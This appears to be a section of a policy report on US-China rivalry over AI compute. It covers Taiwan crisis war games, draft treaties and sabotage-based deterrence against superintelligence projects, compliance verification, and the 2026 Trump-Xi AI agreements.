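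In the simulation, the China team tried to gain influence without fighting. It offered incentives to foreign experts, restricted Taiwan's farm exports and tourism, and bought stakes in TSMC and ASML, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*. CNAS (2022) reports that Taiwan wanted to remain the dominant chipmaker to keep the protection that position gave it, which conflicted with the American team's desire for a safer chip supply. Neither could stop the Chinese pressure alone.

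RAND's exercise, completed in 2022, examined a more severe crisis. Officials from the executive branch, people from Congress and industry representatives responded in separate groups to a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan. The organisers scripted China's moves and excluded war. When chip exports stopped, the players found only bad choices: letting China have Taiwan or accepting an economic depression. Most had not realised how much depended on Taiwan or how long it would take to build new factories.

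No published exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have included a cut-off of China's compute. Three come close to parts of the problem:

- In November 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another think tank, described an exercise called "Energy Siege" in FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025). Its first scenario began with Chinese cyber operations and administrative measures that gradually became an undeclared energy quarantine of Taiwan. Two more examined a prolonged quarantine and what might follow if the United States and its G7 allies did not intervene at once.
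- Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report six runs of a game in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year. Players who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage took more seriously the options that would help American AI but make a crisis less stable.
- In July 2026 members of Congress played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing, as CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes. The scenario combined a quarantine of Taiwan with preparations for cyberattacks.

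Predd and colleagues' result is the most directly relevant to Thompson's argument. Believing AI would be decisive made their American players more willing to accept danger, and Thompson expects the Chinese to reason the same way.

None of these games can show how likely a war is. Suppose a game ends the same way in all of its *n* runs. Even if the runs are independent, they rule out with 95 per cent confidence only chances below

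0.05^(1/*n*).

If every run of a war game produces the same outcome, the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on that outcome's probability is 5 per cent for one run, 61 per cent for six and 89 per cent for 26. CNAS ran its game once, so an outcome that happened in it could still be quite unlikely. CSIS ran its Taiwan blockade game 26 times, as described in its *Report Launch*, but changed the conditions from one run to the next. More runs would also not correct a mistaken rule or make American experts think like Chinese leaders. Neither CNAS nor RAND tested whether losing chips leads to fighting, because CNAS asked what China could do short of war and RAND ruled war out. The games are more useful for finding things that planners have overlooked, such as how long it would take to replace lost factories.

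### A crisis in steps

RAND's scenario is a starting point for working out how a compute cut-off might affect a crisis. China announces a quarantine of Taiwan and inspects all ships and aircraft. Most trade continues, but Beijing forbids Taiwan to send advanced chips to the United States. Nobody has fired a shot, and American data centres keep running on the chips they already have.

Washington can respond by ending rentals of compute to Chinese companies. Based on the forecast mentioned earlier, this might remove a third of the compute they use, though only where operators complied. It would take effect quickly but hardly affect China's navy. Beijing could reply by stopping magnet exports, and American factories would begin to close within weeks.

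In RAND's scenario, Taiwan then tries to avoid taking sides by stopping all exports of advanced chips, and Beijing retaliates by cutting the island's fuel imports to a trickle. Homes keep their electricity but factories shut, and Taiwan's chip output falls to zero. From then on, each side's position depends on how long its supplies last:

| Supply | Who depends on it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
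| Rented computing time | Chinese AI companies | Hours after a cut-off |
| Imported fuel | Taiwan's homes and chip factories | Probably weeks |
| Magnets | American and allied manufacturers | Weeks |
| AI chips already installed | Both sides | Years |

Fuel and magnets run short well before installed chips wear out, so a quarantine would put pressure on Taiwan and Western manufacturers first. Martin and colleagues point out that China would suffer too, because a worldwide slump would reduce demand for its goods. They think the outcome might depend on how long Beijing could endure that loss.

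Washington gains little by ending rentals on the first day of a quarantine. Chinese companies lose compute, but Beijing no longer has that loss to fear and has one less reason not to cut off Taiwan's fuel. Washington could instead announce that rentals would end if fuel stopped arriving and resume when the quarantine ended. RAND's *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* similarly recommends preparing economic measures in advance and letting China know that the plans exist. But Chinese companies would use the warning to copy their models and move important work home.

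China has more to gain from acting early, for reasons that have little to do with compute. A Chinese analyst with naval contacts told McKinney and Harris that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 to respond. If that is even roughly right, surprise matters far more to Beijing than access to rented chips. The danger of an early attack is greatest if Beijing believes that American ships are about to break the quarantine. A compute cut-off could increase that danger by convincing Chinese leaders that trade would never resume, as Japan's leaders concluded about oil in 1941.

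Taiwan's threat to destroy its factories also becomes a weaker deterrent as the crisis goes on. Once the factories lose power, China is already managing without their chips, so by invading it would lose only the chance of getting them back. That chance may still matter. Participants in a 2024 exercise on Taiwan's chip industry expected orders for advanced chips to return once undamaged factories restarted, DIGITIMES reports, whereas replacing destroyed factories would take years. A quarantine therefore lets Beijing impose its own chip cut-off, which it can tighten or lift, while destroying the factories with missiles would end both the West's supply and China's leverage over it.

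## Proposals to enforce an AI agreement by withholding compute

Several researchers have considered how to use compute as leverage in a dispute about AI itself, rather than one about Taiwan. In this dispute, Washington and Beijing each fear that the other will build a decisive system first. That system is usually artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It might let one government dominate every other, or it might escape human control. A mutual promise not to build it would run into the commitment problem, so the two governments would need a way to enforce the promise.

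### A treaty that denies chips to outsiders

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed plan, a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes building superintelligence with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

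The draft limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a new model:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Developers could also use no more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

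To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities open to inspectors. This threshold is about 47 times lower than that of the American rule on rented computing, which applies only above about 760 H100s. Scher and colleagues would exempt smaller owners because 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

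Limits on compute would not be enough by themselves. Better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and better AI chips. Withholding chips would do little to stop researchers from thinking of better methods, so governments would have to keep track of people as well as machines, starting with the roughly 5,000 researchers whom Scher and colleagues count at the leading companies.

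The cut-off in this plan targets countries that refuse to join. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to outsiders would be denied by default. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries under inspection, though the coalition could end that too. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then turn to cyberattacks, seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres.

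The draft gives the United States and China much less power over each other. They would be the first two members of its Executive Council, which can act only by consensus, so each could veto a surprise inspection of its own sites or an order to disable its own chips. Either country could block the other's medium-sized training runs, because inspectors from both must approve them. But if one suspected the other of a serious violation, it would have to rely on its own spies, sanctions and armed forces. The United States could also stop selling chips to China, since the draft does not oblige any member to sell.

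China would have good reasons to sign. It could buy advanced chips again, it would no longer have to fear an American superintelligence, and it would get the same veto as the United States despite having far less compute. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the plan's drawbacks.

But China would also have to stop trying to catch up in chips. The research ban would cover advances in AI chip manufacturing, and transfers of chip-making machines would need the Council's consensus, so Washington could keep blocking them. The draft is strict about machines because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. A Chinese government that expects another cut-off one day would find these limits the hardest part to accept. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

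### Deterrence by sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, have little faith in such treaties. They argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would prevent, and that governments would break a treaty with no threat of force behind it. They rely instead on rivals disabling the project of any state that tried to gain dominance through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

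Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of escalation against an AI project. A rival would begin by spying on the project, then secretly tamper with the training so that the model turned out worse. Next would come open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They believe this deterrent already exists, because the largest data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

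Sabotage would let China cut off American compute without controlling any part of the chip supply. The United States has far more data centres, so it has more to lose. China would not have to sign anything, because the deterrent only requires that both governments know it exists.

This strategy uses chip controls mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need licences that recorded where each advanced chip went, officials would inspect data centres, and chips could report their location or stop working if smuggled. These controls are modelled on those for enriched uranium. Hendrycks and his co-authors think China might track its own chips because neither it nor the United States would gain if they went missing, which is also why Washington wanted Russia to guard its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

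Deterrence of this kind works only if the rival can find the project. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect developers to be able to spread one training run over many sites. A run that needed 100,000 H100s could use 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and roughly 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Sabotaging only some of the sites could still cause a long delay. If a rival disabled 18 of the 20, the other two would need more than three years to finish a four-month run.

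Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. Hendrycks and his co-authors count this as an advantage, but it also makes it easy to blame a rival for an accident. Governments also haven't agreed on which projects would justify an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that they spell out the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. These measures would require much of the diplomacy that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

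### When one side owns most of the chips

Scher and Thiergart studied how governments could check that a rival was keeping an AI agreement. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras. Operators could record how they used every chip-hour, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted. It might also be possible to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but an outside link that is fast enough only to send out a finished model's answers, not to exchange the data that training requires. Most of these methods need years of development, though inspectors with enough access could do some of the work sooner.

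Scher and Thiergart end with several hypothetical scenarios. In one, an American company working with the US government builds an AI system in early 2026 that can do almost any job a person could do remotely. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the United States will use the system to build superintelligence, and threatens war unless it slows down. The US government agrees, to avoid a conflict that might turn nuclear. Because China has so few chips, inspectors mostly monitor American data centres. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

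The figure of 80 per cent is close to Epoch AI's estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. In this story the country with few chips makes the demands, and it threatens force because it has no supplies to withhold. American control over chips is little help to Washington, because a cut-off would take little from China that it had not already lost and would widen the gap that frightened Beijing. Denying China compute for a long time could therefore make this kind of confrontation more likely.

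Denial has one advantage for an agreement. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls that concentrate chips in a few countries reduce the number of governments whose cooperation inspectors need. They add that if the American lead were secure enough, Washington might be able to control the most advanced AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while. China would then depend on American self-restraint, which it has no reason to trust.

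In this scenario, China would gladly sign the agreement, but the United States would do so only if it believed China's threat of war, which might be a bluff.

The country with more chips could also break an agreement faster. Used at half its capacity, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so *N* of them complete a run of *F* operations in

*F* / (*N* × 10¹⁵) seconds.

Suppose each country secretly prepared a run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit, and used a tenth of the compute it had at the end of 2025:

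| | H100-equivalents used | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| China | 200,000 | About 58 days |
| United States | 1,400,000 | About 8 days |

A ban on chip sales could not stop either run. To stop such a breakout, a rival would need inspectors who noticed it at once and a way to switch off or destroy the chips within days.

### Whether restraint needs enforcing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that an agreement would need much less enforcement than this. The argument that the United States must beat China to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If so, Katzke and Futerman reply, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept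 control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government would rather hold back, as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. With the numbers that Katzke and Futerman use as an illustration, a government's payoffs are:

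| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

If the chance that the rival holds back is *q*, holding back is at least as good as racing when

10*q* ≥ 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* ≥ 1/9.

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification can be far from perfect and that penalties may hardly be needed, because a government would need to be only 11 per cent confident that its rival would comply. On their view, satellites would detect the construction of huge data centres and the fear of war would discourage cheating, so nobody would have to threaten to withhold compute.

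The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone, which is set at 2. If a government valued that outcome at 9, it would hold back only if it were at least 50 per cent confident that its rival would too. If it valued the outcome above 10, it would race whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

In another example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds the technology, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If Washington considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, it will race, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence, which is a stricter standard than in the earlier example. Katzke and Futerman would add the dangers of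 war and of a coup to the risks of racing, which lowers the required confidence. How far it falls depends on how seriously leaders take those dangers, and officials who want to race presumably take them less seriously.

The payoff table also treats the two countries as equals. A government with seven times its rival's compute may expect to win a race and so value racing more highly, while its rival, expecting to lose, would be eager to sign an agreement. This too would make the United States harder to persuade than China.

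Katzke and Futerman also consider why arms control is rare, citing research by Coe and Vaynman, who found that inspections often reveal too little to prove compliance or so much that they endanger the inspected country's security. Inspections of a superintelligence project might avoid this problem, because the project would need enormous data centres unlike those that run everyday AI. Armed forces could keep their own AI in other buildings, where inspectors would not see it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that such inspections would become harder if developers learned to train over many small sites.

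### Making both sides vulnerable

American control over chips is one-sided, which gives China a reason to escape it. An agreement might last longer if both countries stood to lose compute by breaking it. *Superintelligence Strategy* refers briefly to "joint off-switches" and takes the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a precedent. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

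Scher and colleagues mention several arrangements of this kind but left them out of their draft. Each country could have a switch to permanently shut down the other's clusters, or new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Both would depend on chip devices that nobody has yet made secure. The two countries could also put important data centres in third countries, where the host could seize or destroy them if the owner's government left the agreement.

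Data centres on neutral ground would need no new technology, but moving the same share of each country's compute there would not make the two countries equally vulnerable. At the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents and the United States about 14 million. If each moved half abroad and then lost it, the American lead at home would still be seven to one. For both to have 2 million at home, the United States would have to move 12 million abroad, or 86 per cent of its compute, which few American governments would consider.

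The host country would also have to be willing to seize a superpower's property. Malaysia, for example, relies on the United States for chips and on Chinese companies for much of its data-centre business, so it could expect punishment for acting against either. A government planning to leave the agreement could also copy its models to computers at home first.

The draft treaty already includes some shared control of supply. The Council must approve by consensus any transfer of chip-making machines, even between members, so Beijing could stop ASML from equipping a new TSMC or Intel factory, and Washington could stop it from equipping SMIC. The Council could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips to prevent stockpiling. But existing factories would keep running, and nearly all the advanced ones belong to American allies or Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept international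 inspections without being a party to the treaty, as it does for nuclear materials.

One objection to all these arrangements is that they take away too much sovereignty. The draft lets a country leave with 12 months' notice, but this right would be worth little because the country would first have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making machines. Scher and colleagues answer that one country's superintelligence would endanger everyone, and they cite precedents for intrusive inspection, including 13 years of American and Soviet monitoring at former missile factories. However, those inspectors checked a few military sites, whereas AI inspectors would enter data centres that serve much of the economy. Penalties also have limits, as North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions.

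The other main objection is that a government can break out of the agreement within days or weeks as long as the chips exist. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that inspectors and determined governments could prevent a breakout. That would be difficult, because inspectors might have only eight days. A remote switch could act in time, but it would bring back the danger that one side might use it first in a crisis.

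### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these proposals. Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026), although Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI at the time. When Xi visited the White House later that month, he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, and Trump resisted (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

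The September summit produced a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November.

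The US and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they discussed superintelligence but did not go into a definition. In September the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. A treaty would need a much narrower definition. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

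The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reports. Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Counting chips would not help verify compliance, because an inspector who knew exactly how much compute an army had would still not know whether an officer had approved a strike.

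None of the announced terms limits training, provides for inspectors or makes access to compute depend on good conduct. The incident channel is the most useful of them. Scher and colleagues recommend AI hotlines between the two governments as an early step, and a channel could help stop either side from mistaking an accident in a data centre for sabotage. But it will work only if each side believes what the other says.

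According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said from the start that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead in AI, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. The American rule on rented computing then came with no offer to relax it in return for limits on Chinese AI. Anyone in Beijing who had predicted this would find it harder to believe that accepting such limits would restore China's access to compute.
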